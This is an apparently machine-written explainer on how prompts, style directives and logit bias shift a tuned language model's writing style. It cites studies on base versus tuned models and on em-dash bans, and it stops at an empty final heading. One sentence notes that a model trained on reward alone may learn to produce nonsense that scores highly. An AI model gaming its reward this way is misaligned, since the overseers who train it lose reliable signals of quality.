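# How far system prompts, logit bias and style directives can change a fine-tuned language model's writing style

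## Where a model's default style comes from and what can be changed while it runs

A large language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are language models that their developers have trained further to answer questions and carry out requests. This training gives each assistant a default voice, the surface style it uses when nobody asks for another. Surface style covers wording, punctuation, formatting and tone rather than content.

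People who want a model to write in a different style usually cannot retrain it. They can change the prompt, and with some models they can also adjust the scores that determine which words it is likely to produce. How well this works depends largely on how success is defined.

### One token at a time

A model reads and writes in tokens. A token is usually a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. To produce the next one, the model takes in the context, which is everything so far: any instructions, the user's question, and whatever part of the answer it has already written. From the context it computes a logit, a raw score, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities:

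$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose that after "The results were" only three tokens were in play: "clear" with a logit of 3, "mixed" with 2 and "dire" with 0. The exponentials are about 20.1, 7.4 and 1, so the probabilities come to roughly 70.5, 26 and 3.5 per cent. The program draws one token at random in those proportions, a step called sampling. The chosen token joins the context and the cycle starts again. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Steer Model beyond Assistant*, write the cycle compactly as

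$$x_t \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x_{<t}), \qquad p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \mathrm{softmax}(z_t)$$

where $x_{<t}$ is the context and $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, the numbers that training sets and that stay fixed while the model runs.

A model's style comes from the probabilities it assigns to each next token, not from a separate style setting. A model that overuses em dashes, for example, gives the dash a somewhat higher logit in many contexts. The text it has already written also affects what it writes next. Mahapatra (2026), in *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse*, proposes that this makes headings and lists especially persistent, because once one has appeared, the most likely continuations are more of the same.

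Temperature, which controls how random the sampling is, has little effect on style. At temperature zero the program always takes the top-scoring token, and at one it samples from the model's probabilities unchanged. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained a classifier to tell which of two sampling methods had produced an answer from Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. Its accuracy never exceeded 59.6%, where guessing gives 50%. Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, also found no systematic effect in English or Czech, with exceptions such as one version of GPT-3.5 that imitated human style very well at temperature one and very badly at zero.

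### Before and after tuning

A base model is a language model trained only to predict text. Instruction tuning is all the later training, on example answers or rewards, that turns it into an assistant. Two invented answers to the question of why bread goes stale illustrate how tuning can change a model's style. A base model might continue: "Mostly it's the starch going hard again, not the loaf drying out. Fridge makes it worse. Mine lasts two days in a paper bag and after that it's toast." After tuning, the same model might write: "Great question! Bread goes stale primarily due to **starch retrogradation**, a process in which starch molecules recrystallize. To keep your loaf fresh, store it at room temperature and avoid refrigeration."

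The two answers contain nearly the same facts. The base model could just as well have written an encyclopaedia paragraph or nine more questions about bread, because it continues whatever kind of document the context resembles. The tuned model gives something like the second answer nearly every time.

Reinhart and colleagues (2025) made the most detailed comparison in *Do LLMs write like humans?* They took about 1,000 words from each of thousands of English texts, from academic articles to television scripts, and split each excerpt in half. Six models continued the first half, and the researchers compared each continuation with the human second half on 66 grammatical and lexical features. Four of the models were the base and tuned versions of two sizes of Llama 3. The other two were OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini, which are publicly available only in tuned form.

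The tuned models used present participial clauses ("leaning on his agility") at two to five times the human rate, and nouns formed from verbs, such as "deforestation", at one and a half to two times the human rate. The GPT-4o models used "camaraderie" and "tapestry" more than 100 times as often as people did. On most of these measures, the base Llama models were much closer to the human texts, and the larger models were no closer than the smaller ones.

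The result is a problem for anyone hoping to fix style with a prompt. The tuned models had about 500 words of the passage and an explicit instruction to match its style, tone and diction, while the base models had only the passage.

Milička and colleagues ran a similar test on a corpus of British English, scoring texts on six broad dimensions such as narrative versus non-narrative. The base version of Llama 3.1 did best. Its continuations differed from the human second halves about as much as those halves differed from the first halves. The tuned version failed completely on some texts. In a memoir passage about the word "hope", base Llama kept the writer's plain style, while GPT-4.5, a tuned model, wrote "real, deep, soul-sustaining hope".

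Detectors of machine-written text separate tuned models from base models even more sharply. In *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave base and tuned versions of the same models the same human-written openings and kept only continuations similar in length to the human one. The detector Pangram flagged 98.5% of the tuned texts and 9.2% of the base texts, while GPTZero, another detector, flagged 84.5% and 2.9%. These tools presumably target assistant-written text, so a low score does not prove that base text reads like a person's. On a separate measure, overlap with a large collection of mostly human text, the base continuations fell between the human and the tuned ones in all five genres.

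Tuning also seems to narrow the range of what a model writes. *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (2026) found that tuning widened the gap in predictability between human and model continuations in 18 to 20 of 22 comparisons. *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap* (2026) measured how often a reply reuses grammatical constructions from the previous turn. Base models were at or near the human rate, and every tuned model was above it. But the tuned models' replies also overlapped more with unrelated turns, so the reuse seems to come more from a smaller stock of constructions than from copying.

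Mahapatra disputes that tuning causes the default style. He counted 24 features, including headings, stock phrases and punctuation marks, and found no statistically significant difference between the base and tuned versions of four models in how far they diverged from human text. He attributes the style to the context in which people use assistants. Most requests call for formal exposition, which has more headings and lists than the average web page, so the output does too.

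This is surely partly right, but the statistics support it only weakly. Average divergence rose in three of the four pairs, in one of them from about 8 times the human rate to about 105. Headings alone account for about 87 of that 105, and a change in an average dominated by one feature will rarely be statistically significant, even if the effect is real. The continuation experiments are also hard to explain by context alone, because the base and tuned models were continuing the same passage.

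Tuning can also remove mannerisms. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) reports a small trial in which the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B each wrote ten essays. The base model used four em dashes in 8,186 words, while the tuned model used none in 9,241 words and fewer formatting marks as well. Four dashes are weak evidence, but a decrease is the opposite of what the em dash's reputation as a sign of AI writing would suggest. A tuned model's habits depend on how its developer tuned it.

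That may be why tuned models are easy to tell apart. Sun and colleagues used a classifier to identify which of four models had written a text. It was correct 87.3% of the time for base models and 96.3% for their tuned versions, compared with 25% for guessing. The two groups answered different kinds of prompt, which may explain part of the gap. Such a classifier relies on an authorship signature, the combined pattern of small habits that identifies who or what wrote a text.

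### The levers

Four methods of changing a model's voice while it runs recur in the literature. From least to most direct, they are persona prompts, style directives, generated style profiles and logit bias.

In a persona prompt, the user describes a person or character and asks the model to write as them. This description usually goes into the system prompt, which is text placed before the conversation to set how the model behaves throughout. (For newer OpenAI models, the equivalent is a "developer message", according to OpenAI's *Create chat completion* reference page.) A persona prompt adds context before the model computes any logits, so it can shift style only as far as the weights connect the description with a way of writing.

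Models sometimes follow a persona instruction poorly. Dong and colleagues give the example of a model that is told to play a six-year-old and, when asked for the melting point of iron, replies that it is 1,538 degrees Celsius. Still, a system prompt can change style considerably. When Milička and colleagues replaced a one-line instruction to GPT-3.5 with the long system prompt that OpenAI had used for ChatGPT, the resulting texts grouped by style with those of GPT-4 and GPT-4o instead of GPT-3.5's own. In English, the change also made them less like the human originals.

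A style directive is an explicit instruction about how to write, such as "use no em dashes". The user states the rule, so the model has less to infer than from a persona, but the rule enters at the same point and works through the same weights. A set of directives is hard to make complete because, as Dong and colleagues point out, nobody can be expected to list every constraint implied by "act like a child".

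To generate a style profile, a user gives a model samples of someone's prose, the model writes a set of directives based on them, and those directives go into the context of later requests. Sun and colleagues similarly had models describe the habits of chat assistants from their answers. The descriptions included observations such as that ChatGPT tended to give in-depth explanations and Claude concise, direct answers. Descriptions this general are accurate enough to be useful but much too coarse to reproduce a voice. A profile can list finer habits, but any habit the describing model leaves out never reaches the model that does the writing.

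With logit bias, the user supplies a list of token IDs and a number for each. At every step, the program adds each number to its token's logit after the model computes its scores and before softmax. In OpenAI's reference, the numbers range from −100 to 100, and −100 should ban a token, meaning that the model practically never chooses it. The effect does not depend on whether the model would have followed an instruction.

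The drawback is that logit bias applies equally whether or not a sentence needs the token. It also acts on tokens, which don't always match whole words. OpenAI warns that "time" with a space before it is a different token from "time" without one, and that penalising part of a word can affect other words containing the same piece.

Logit bias is also the control people are least likely to have. Microsoft's documentation for OpenAI's o-series reasoning models (models that work through a problem before answering) lists it as unsupported, and OpenAI says in its reference that support varies by model.

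### Four tests of an override

"It worked" can mean several things when someone tries to change a model's style. Four tests pull them apart.

1. The named feature disappears. If the instruction was to avoid em dashes, count the em dashes. This is the cheapest test to run.
2. No near-equivalent replaces it. OpenAI's own example of logit bias bans "pot" from a sentence about making soup, and notes that the response might include "saucepan" instead. A dash can come back as a spaced hyphen in the same way, with the rhythm of the sentence untouched.
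3. The authorship signature moves. A classifier that could identify the model before the change should find it harder afterwards. If the aim was to sound like a particular person, the text should also move towards that person, since a text can drift away from the default without getting any closer to the target.
4. The change lasts without damaging meaning or grammar. It should hold to the end of a long answer or conversation, and the text should still say what it needed to say.

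An intervention can remove a specific style feature without removing the signature that identifies the model. Sun and colleagues told four tuned models to answer in plain text, without lists, bold type or other formatting. The models could follow the instruction, but a classifier still identified which model had written a text 91.4% of the time, down from 96.3%. Asking for imitation may not remove the signature either. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026), six models wrote reviews in the manner of individual reviewers, and each model's reviews formed a separate cluster on a two-dimensional map. Such maps distort distances, so this evidence is only suggestive.

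The fourth test detects a different kind of failure. Dong and colleagues strengthened system prompts by contrastive decoding, which exaggerates the difference between the logits a model computes with the custom prompt and those it computes with a default one. At the highest setting, Qwen-2.5-14B's average error in matching the reading level of the writer it was imitating fell from 3.4 school grades to 1.8, but its strict accuracy on a separate benchmark of precise instructions fell from 66.9% to 61.0%. At a gentler setting, the average error was 2.1 grades and accuracy rose slightly, so the loss of accuracy came from strengthening the prompt too much.

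Not everyone needs a method that passes all four tests. A newspaper that bans em dashes may need only the first, while a novelist who wants a draft in her own voice needs the third and fourth and may not care about dashes. Most of the experiments in the following sections use only one or two of the tests, and a success on those doesn't show that the method would pass the others.

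## Why training might outweigh an instruction, and why it might not

Training and instructions both change the probability of the next token, so training's effect on a choice can outweigh an instruction's. For one common kind of training, an exact formula gives the size of training's effect. The formula explains how an instruction can weaken a habit and still leave it stronger than it was before tuning. It also allows for the possibility that training makes an instruction much more powerful.

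### What a reward does to the odds

Much instruction tuning works by reward. The model writes an answer, a scoring program (often another model trained on people's preferences) gives the answer a number, and training raises the probability of answers that score well. Developers usually subtract a penalty for leaving the starting model, because a model that pursues the score alone may learn to write nonsense that happens to score highly. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, states the goal as finding the tuned model $q$ that maximises

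$$\mathbb{E}_q[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, a)$$

Here $a$ is the starting model, which gives each possible answer $y$ a probability $a(y)$. The reward for that answer is $r(y)$, and $\mathbb{E}_q[r]$ is the average reward of the answers that $q$ writes. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,a)$, measures how far $q$'s probabilities have moved from $a$'s. It is zero if the two are identical and positive otherwise. The positive number $\beta$ sets how heavily the penalty counts. Exactly one model does best:

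$$q^*(y) = \frac{a(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

$Z$ is the sum of the numerator over all possible answers, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Substituting $q^*$ into the goal turns it into $\beta \log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,q^*)$. The first term doesn't depend on $q$, and the second reaches its maximum of zero only when $q$ equals $q^*$, so $q^*$ is the optimum. Physicists call $q^*$ the Boltzmann distribution, and Dymetman notes that people working on language models largely rediscovered it.

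Reward training multiplies the starting probabilities rather than replacing them, so if two answers earn the same reward, the one that was twice as likely before training is still twice as likely afterwards.

Suppose that before tuning, a model would put an em dash at a given clause break 10% of the time, which is odds of 1 to 9. Suppose also that the reward term $r/\beta$ is 1.5 higher for the dash than for the alternatives. Tuning then multiplies the odds by $e^{1.5}$, or about 4.48, and the probability rises to about 33%. If a user adds "avoid em dashes" and this divides the odds by three, the probability falls to about 14%. That removes more than half the dashes, but the model still uses more of them than it did before tuning. The instruction would have to divide the odds by 4.48 to bring the probability back to 10%, and by about 49 to bring it down to 1%.

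The formula covers whole answers, but the example applies it to a single token. For a single token, the factor is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over all the ways the starting model might continue after that token. Training can therefore make dashes more likely even if nobody rewarded them, as long as texts that contain them tend to score well for other reasons. Real training also stops short of the ideal solution.

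A bigger assumption is that the two effects multiply, so that the directive divides the odds by three whatever training did. This may not hold for real models. The closest evidence is *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025), which asked Llama 3.1 8B yes-or-no questions about whether it would say certain things. The study pushed the model towards an unusual personality with up to 128 example exchanges in the prompt and with activation steering, which changes a model's internal numerical state while it runs. A statistical model in which the two effects multiply the odds predicted the answers very well, with a correlation of 0.98 on data held out from the fitting. But the study didn't test written directives, and it measured one-word answers rather than prose style.

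If effects do multiply, changes will be hardest to see in the strongest habits. Dividing the odds by three takes a 33% habit to 14%, but a 99% habit only to 97%. Some habits are also far more exaggerated than the dash in the example. Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025), in *Antislop*, found that "It's not X, it's Y" constructions were 6.3 times as common in some models' fiction as in human writing, while Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, used the name "Elara" about 85,000 times as often as people do. Those ratios compare models with people, not with their own base versions, so they are only a rough guide to what tuning did. Still, even an instruction that cut the odds by a factor of fifty would leave "Elara" far more common than in human writing.

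### When the reward is for following the instruction

The best reason to expect an instruction to override the default style is that the reward can depend on the prompt. Suppose some training requests forbid dashes, and answers that use them score badly. Under such a request, the dash's reward term might be −3 instead of +1.5. If the directive still divides the odds by three as well, the probability of a dash falls to about 0.2%. Without the directive, the same model uses a dash a third of the time. Training can therefore produce both a strong default style and a model that departs from it when instructed.

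Something like this may have happened with ChatGPT. OpenAI announced GPT‑5.1 in November 2025 and described it as "better at following your instructions". Gizmodo reported that users could now tell ChatGPT to leave out em dashes, but that OpenAI had not made them rarer by default.

Experiments confirm that developers can train this kind of obedience. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) added constraints that a short program can check to ordinary requests, and rewarded a model for meeting them. Tülu 3, an open 8-billion-parameter model, improved from 82.4 to 92.2 on a benchmark with types of constraint it had been trained on. On 58 types it had not been trained on, it improved from 28.9 to 45.9, which is a large gain, though it still broke these constraints more often than not.

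The training even made some models put the rule before the task. When asked for a tiramisu recipe that never repeats a word, most models prioritise the recipe over the rule, but the models that Pyatkin and colleagues trained tended to do the opposite. The training also lowered Tülu's score on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general chat answers, from about 34 to 21.

Training can reward a correct word count more easily than a good imitation of someone's style, because a program can check the word count. *VerIF* (2025) uses a large reasoning model to judge constraints such as style during training, and reports good generalisation to kinds of constraint that the training left out. The training examples in *Beyond the Trade-off* (2025) include requests for "an encyclopedic style" and for the style of Shakespeare. A model may therefore have been rewarded many times for imitating Shakespeare, but it has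 to generalise from its training to match the style of a user's own emails.

How much training outweighs an instruction varies a great deal between models. *Inverse IFEval* (2025) tests whether models follow instructions that contradict the conventions of their training data, such as a request for advice on several points with no bullets, lists or paragraph breaks. On its English questions about unconventional formatting, GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting scored 72.7 and DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 30.3. Models that reason before answering usually did better. The reasoning version of Qwen3-235B scored 57.9 and the ordinary version 21.7, perhaps because a model that plans its answer can restate the rule before it starts writing. But DeepSeek-R1, which also reasons first, scored only 29.3. The category has about 40 English questions, so small differences could be due to chance, but a gap of 40 points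 probably isn't. All of these are 2025 models, so the scores are better evidence of how much training matters than of what current models can do.

### How small lapses add up

Even a model that nearly always follows a directive has many chances to break it. If a text contains 40 places where a dash would fit, and the model lapses at 2% of them, the chance of at least one dash is

$$1 - 0.98^{40} \approx 0.55$$

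So a model that avoids an em dash at each clause break 98% of the time fails a "no em dashes" test more than half the time. At the 0.2% rate from the previous example, about 8% of texts would contain a dash, and at the 14% rate, nearly all would. For 95% of texts to contain no dashes, the model would have to use one at only about 0.13% of clause breaks, or one in nearly 800.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the same arithmetic for long tasks, where a success rate of $p$ per step gives $p^t$ after $t$ steps. They note that this assumes a constant error rate and independent errors, and show that real models violate the assumption. In their experiments, models kept a running total over many turns, looking up each number in a list. When the researchers planted mistakes in earlier turns, the models made more mistakes later. Using bigger models didn't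 fix this, but having the models reason before each answer did.

If dashes behave similarly, one that slips through will make others more likely, so a text with one dash is likely to have several. This doesn't affect the 55% figure, which depends only on the lapse rate before the first dash appears.

*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) objects to the independence assumption on different grounds, arguing that errors are concentrated in a few key tokens and that the error rate elsewhere approaches zero. For style, this concentration makes little difference. If only four of the 40 opportunities carried any risk, with a 20% lapse rate at each, the chance of at least one lapse would be 59%, slightly higher than before. The result changes much more if the risk varies between texts. Suppose one text in five has a 10% lapse rate at every opportunity and the other four have none. The average is still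 2%, but only about 20% of texts will contain a dash. The directive would then work every time for a user with a safe kind of text and fail almost every time for a user with a risky kind.

Models can lapse more often as a conversation gets longer. *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) collected constraints from real chats, such as "All responses must be snarky", and tested 11 models in simulated conversations of 50 turns. With a single constraint, given at the start, average accuracy fell by 26% between the first turn and the last. With three at once it fell by 38%, and when the user added the three one at a time it fell by 63%. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, lost no more than 12% with one constraint but 25% with three. Another model judged the answers and, in a check, wrongly failed about one in nine compliant ones, so the absolute scores are probably too low, but that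 error wouldn't by itself produce a steady decline. When a new constraint replaced the old one, accuracy returned to its starting level and then fell faster than before.

A model may drift from a requested style even when it hasn't forgotten the instruction. *Style Amnesia* (2025) tested models that talk aloud and found that they drifted from a requested speaking style even though they could repeat the instruction when asked. Putting the instruction in the system message didn't help. The paper tested speaking style, so the result may not apply to prose.

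### Is tuning shallow?

Training might change very few of a model's token choices, though the number can't be worked out from the reward formula alone. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, had a tuned model, Llama 2 Chat, answer 1,000 questions. At every position in each answer, they gave the base model the same question and preceding text, and checked where it ranked the token that the tuned model had chosen. That token was the base model's first choice 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time.

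The remaining tokens, roughly one in thirteen, were mostly stylistic. They included "Thank", "However", "Here" (as in "Here are some") and the beginning of "Remember", which tends to introduce a closing reminder. In an answer about a dog breed, the base model would also have chosen the name "Chihuahua" and most of the facts. The differences were largest near the start of an answer and shrank as it went on.

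Lin and colleagues took this as support for the superficial alignment hypothesis, the idea that models learn nearly everything they know in pretraining and that tuning mostly teaches them which format to use. They then gave strong base models a system prompt and three example answers in the assistant style. Without any tuning, these models matched or beat some tuned ones on ratings of qualities such as clarity and engagement.

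*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) gives some support to the idea that tuning changes only a few tokens, most of them early. In one of its examples, opening with "To find" was enough to turn a base model's direct answer into a structured one. If tuning works this way, a prompt that changes those tokens back might fix the rest of the response too, but the example doesn't establish that style is this easy to steer.

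But the same data also fit the view that training outweighs an instruction. The tokens that tuning changed are the stylistic ones, so a style directive has to reverse exactly what the model was trained to do. A question about dogs doesn't have this problem, because tuning left the facts about dogs alone. The method also makes the change look smaller than it is. At each position, the base model was continuing text that the tuned model had already written, and after "Thank you for asking! The" almost any model will carry on like an assistant. Grammar also nearly determines most tokens in a sentence, so they would be the same in any style.

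Three examples in the prompt were enough to make a base model write in the assistant's voice, whereas Reinhart and colleagues' tuned models kept their own habits even when given a long human passage to match. A base model can imitate many kinds of document, so a few examples are enough to select one. Tuning makes one voice more likely, and a prompt has to overcome that. The two experiments used different models and measures, so the comparison is not clean, but it suggests that a style can be easier to add with a prompt than to remove.

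*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) makes the word "shallow" more precise by measuring how much information it takes to adapt a base model to a task. Its measure is the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score. A program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, raised the accuracy of the base model Olmo 3 32B on school mathematics to 72.2%, when none of the base models had reached 30% unaided. Getting the best scores on following precise instructions took more than a megabyte. The shortest programs were made up of prompts, and their gains were modest. These figures are upper limits, since shorter programs might exist, and they concern base models learning tasks, not tuned models changing their writing style. Still, they show that an adaptation can be tiny compared with pretraining but far larger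 than a typical system prompt.

A change can also be simple inside the network but hard to describe in a prompt. Anand and colleagues averaged the internal states of base and tuned models as they wrote, took the difference, and removed that one component while the tuned model was writing. The share of texts that the detector Pangram flagged as AI-written fell by 73 to 98 percentage points in 8 of 11 models, and by less than six in two others. They had used Pangram to choose where to intervene, which makes the result look stronger, but results from other detectors mostly moved the same way. For many models, then, much of the assistant style lies along a single direction inside the network.

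Later work has also somewhat weakened the hypothesis as a general account of tuning. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) argues that the abilities of reasoning models are less superficial than the earlier findings suggested. *Represented but misread* (2026) finds that the hypothesis holds for how models represent a text but not for the model as a whole, because some tuned models had less of that information available when they answered. Lin and colleagues' token counts came from small models from 2023, and there is little reason to expect the same percentages from a current model. Their observation that style is a large part of what tuning changes has held up better than the idea that tuning changes only style.

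### What a directive leaves unsaid

All of this assumes that the model can tell what the directive requires at each token. "Use no em dashes" meets that condition because it's clear which token the rule excludes at any clause break. "Write like a child" doesn't, because it describes a result without specifying how to produce it.

A model writing a 200-word story about a trip to the zoo makes well over 200 token choices. An instruction to write like a child affects nearly all of them but doesn't settle any. The model still has to choose whether to use the word "enormous", whether to mention lunch before the lions or skip the lions and describe the gift shop, and whether to stop in the middle or finish with what everyone learned that day. It might choose short words and add exclamation marks, the most obvious signs of childish writing, and leave the rest to its defaults. The result would be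 a tidy three-part story with perfect subject-verb agreement and a small moral at the end.

Dong and colleagues call such instructions "opaque shorthand", and their reading-level test is consistent with that description. The models had to imitate writers as young as six. With an ordinary system prompt, all five tended to write above the target level, and their average error ranged from 1.7 to 3.4 school grades. Contrastive decoding reduced the error, so the models must have associated the prompt with simpler writing but applied that association too weakly. Some error remained, however, and strengthening the prompt's effect can't supply details that a model never associated with the prompt.

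A prompt that asks a model to write like a child can also specify short sentences, few subordinate clauses, some spelling mistakes and no moral. Each added rule settles some choices the model would otherwise make by default, but it is also another rule the model can break. If a model has a 95% chance of following each of ten rules throughout an answer, and the lapses are independent, it follows all ten only about 60% of the time.

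## Experiments that tell a model to avoid one feature

Some language models from 2026 stop using em dashes when a prompt tells them to, while some older models only use fewer. The main evidence comes from *The Last Fingerprint*, in which the independent researcher E. M. Freeburg asked twelve tuned models from five companies to write essays and counted the dashes. When the prompt included "Do not use em dashes", Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 used none, but GPT-4.1 still used nearly four per 1,000 words.

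A ban on em dashes is about the easiest style directive a model can get. A model that doesn't follow it will probably struggle with vaguer directives too, but success is only weak evidence that a model can follow those.

### Banning the em dash

In Freeburg's main experiment, each model wrote essays of about 1,000 words on ten everyday topics under two conditions. The first prompt gave only the topic and the length. The second also asked for flowing prose and prohibited markdown, the plain-text notation that chat programs display as headings, bullet points and bold type. The essays totaled about 240,000 words. Gemini 2.5 Pro covered only three topics per condition because of limits on the rate of requests.

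The ban on markdown removed nearly all of it. Eleven models used no headings, bullets, bold type or numbered lists, and Claude Haiku 3.5 used 0.9 of these per 1,000 words. The instruction didn't mention em dashes, and its effect on them varied widely between models. GPT-4.1 went from 10.62 dashes per 1,000 words to 9.10, and DeepSeek V3 from 6.95 to 5.41, but Claude Opus 4.6 went from 9.09 to 0.19. GPT-4o Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash used slightly more dashes than before, though chance could explain the increases. Meta's two Llama models used none in either condition.

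Freeburg then ran a separate experiment on four of the models, adding a third condition that banned em dashes by name. The table gives em dashes per 1,000 words.

| Condition | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek V3 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No style instruction | 11.51 | 8.66 | 8.46 | 0.75 |
| Markdown banned | 8.20 | 4.75 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| Markdown and em dashes banned | 3.86 | 1.57 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

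GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.6 use dashes at fairly similar rates by default, but under the full instructions GPT-4.1 still used a third as many dashes and Opus 4.6 used none. How often a model uses a feature by default is therefore a poor guide to whether a ban will work. This makes sense if developers can reward a feature separately from obedience to instructions about it.

The size of the effect also differs greatly. The two bans together cut GPT-4.1's rate by a factor of three, but Opus 4.6's rate must have fallen much more. If Opus 4.6 wrote about 10,000 words per condition, as in the main experiment, a true rate above 0.3 dashes per 1,000 words would produce no dashes less than 5% of the time. That implies a reduction of at least 28-fold, assuming dashes occur independently. If they cluster, the minimum reduction would be smaller.

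GPT-5.4's result of zero dashes under the explicit ban is less impressive, because it used only 0.75 per 1,000 words without any instruction and 0.15 after the ban on markdown. The explicit ban probably had only one or two dashes left to remove. Most of GPT-5.4's improvement over GPT-4.1 is that it uses fewer dashes by default.

The models differed more on longer essays. Freeburg asked the same four models for 5,000 words on each of three topics. GPT-4.1 used 14.03 dashes per 1,000 words by default and 6.97 with dashes banned. Its three essays under the ban totaled 9,331 words and contained about 65 dashes, or about 22 per essay. Claude Opus 4.6 used 12.91 per 1,000 words by default and none under either ban.

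Freeburg suggests that longer texts need more transitions and so have more places for dashes. That would explain a higher total, but not obviously a higher rate per 1,000 words. Each dash in the text might also make the next one more likely, although the experiment didn't test this.

These results cover only the first of the four tests of an override, whether the named feature disappears. Freeburg counted the em dash character, so a model that switched to a spaced hyphen or a shorter dash would score zero. For the Llama models, Freeburg also checked for double hyphens and en dashes and found none. Substitution is a realistic concern because models differ in which dash they tend to use. In *Your dashes suggest which model you're copy-pasting from*, Keleher repeatedly asked 17 models for the same five social media and blog posts. Gemini 2.5 Flash produced 17 spaced en dashes, Llama 4 Maverick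 produced 13, and neither produced any em dashes.

Keleher's counts also include models newer than Freeburg's. Without any ban, GPT-5.5 used dashes at about 40% of GPT-4.1's rate, and Claude Opus 4.7 at about two thirds. Opus 4.7 put spaces around its em dashes in some answers and not in others, but within each answer it kept to the form it used first. That fits the idea that a model's earlier text affects its later punctuation.

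Punctuation may be harder to control than vocabulary. *Where the Evidence Lives* (2026) examines a companion chatbot, built on one open model, whose persona prompt prohibited the ellipsis and listed poetic words to avoid. The chatbot largely avoided the words, but 13.0% of its replies to users still contained an ellipsis. In *PersonaFactory*, Doan, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) had models rewrite users' messages in the style of invented people. The rewrites almost always followed the person's described use of emoji, but followed punctuation and capitalisation habits only moderately well.

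### Why models use so many dashes

Freeburg argues that em dashes are left over from markdown. Much of the well-organised text on the web, such as software documentation, is in markdown, which uses hyphens to begin list items and rows of hyphens to separate sections. The em dash has no role in markdown, but on this account a model trained on such text learns to mark boundaries with dashes of some kind, and tuning then strengthens or weakens the tendency. When a prompt rules out formatting, the headings and bullets go, but the em dash can stay because it is also ordinary punctuation.

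Freeburg's data support this a little. Models that used more markdown by default also tended to use more dashes, with a correlation of about 0.57. That could be chance, since there were only twelve models and several came from the same company. There are also large exceptions. Claude Opus 4.6 used less than one formatting mark per 1,000 words but more than nine dashes, while GPT-4o Mini used six formatting marks and four dashes.

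The small Llama trial described earlier is the only comparison between a base model and its tuned version, and it doesn't test the main claim because tuning lowered the dash rate there. Freeburg takes the few dashes in the base model as a sign of the underlying tendency. But the theory also depends on tuning having amplified that tendency in models such as GPT-4.1, whose base version OpenAI has not released.

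Freeburg concedes that the theory is hard to falsify, because it can explain frequent dashes as a tendency that tuning amplified and rare dashes as one that tuning suppressed. The theory can also fit opposite results from instructions. It predicts that a ban on markdown will leave em dashes in place, as it mostly did in GPT-4.1. The same ban removed 98% of the dashes in Claude Opus 4.6, but that could equally be evidence that the model treats them as a kind of markdown. A better test would use a model trained mostly on books or speech transcripts. If Freeburg is right, that model should produce few dashes even before tuning.

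Some of these models may also not overuse the dash. In eight published essays by people, totalling 57,232 words, Freeburg found an average of 3.23 em dashes per 1,000 words and a range from 0.33 to 17.12. GPT-4.1 was well above this average in every condition without an explicit ban, but even its long essays were within the range. GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro were close to the average.

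Another explanation is that newer models use more em dashes because they were trained on older books. Goedecke notes in *Why do AI models use so many em-dashes?* that GPT-3.5 didn't overuse them, while GPT-4o used roughly ten times as many. Between the two models, AI companies began scanning printed books for training. Court filings show that Anthropic started in February 2024, and Goedecke assumes that OpenAI did something similar. Dashes in English peaked around 1860 at about 0.35% of the word count, compared with 0.25% to 0.275% in recent decades. If the scanned books were older than the pirated ones companies had used before, newer models would have learned from text with more dashes.

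Old books can't be the whole explanation. Even if companies had replaced all their modern text with writing from 1860, the rate would have risen by 40% at most, and Goedecke wants to explain a tenfold increase. Models could have picked up the habit from old books before tuning amplified it, but tuning would then account for most of the increase. Goedecke also has doubts, including about when OpenAI began scanning and why models that learned their punctuation from old books don't otherwise write like *Moby-Dick*.

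Goedecke also considers whether the people who rated answers during tuning liked dashes. One version is that many raters came from African countries where English has more dashes. But in a collection of Nigerian English, dashes came to only 0.022% of the word count, less than a tenth of the general rate. A simpler version is that raters liked dashes because they make a text sound conversational.

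An account from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supports the simpler version. In an interview with the podcaster Theo Von, replayed in 99% Invisible's *The Em Dash*, Altman said that "a lot of users like em dashes, so we added more em dashes", and that there were now too many. Freeburg cites a 2024 post on X for a similar claim, that OpenAI adjusted the frequency to suit users, and the interview supports it. But Altman didn't mention markdown in the interview, and Freeburg accepts that the acknowledgement doesn't directly address the markdown part of the theory.

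Preference during tuning is the best-supported cause. It can explain why companies with broadly similar training text have produced such different models, and why OpenAI's dash rate fell from 10.62 with GPT-4.1 to 1.43 with GPT-5.4. It doesn't explain why models produced dashes for tuning to favor in the first place. Markdown and old books may both have contributed to that.

### Does naming a feature make it more likely?

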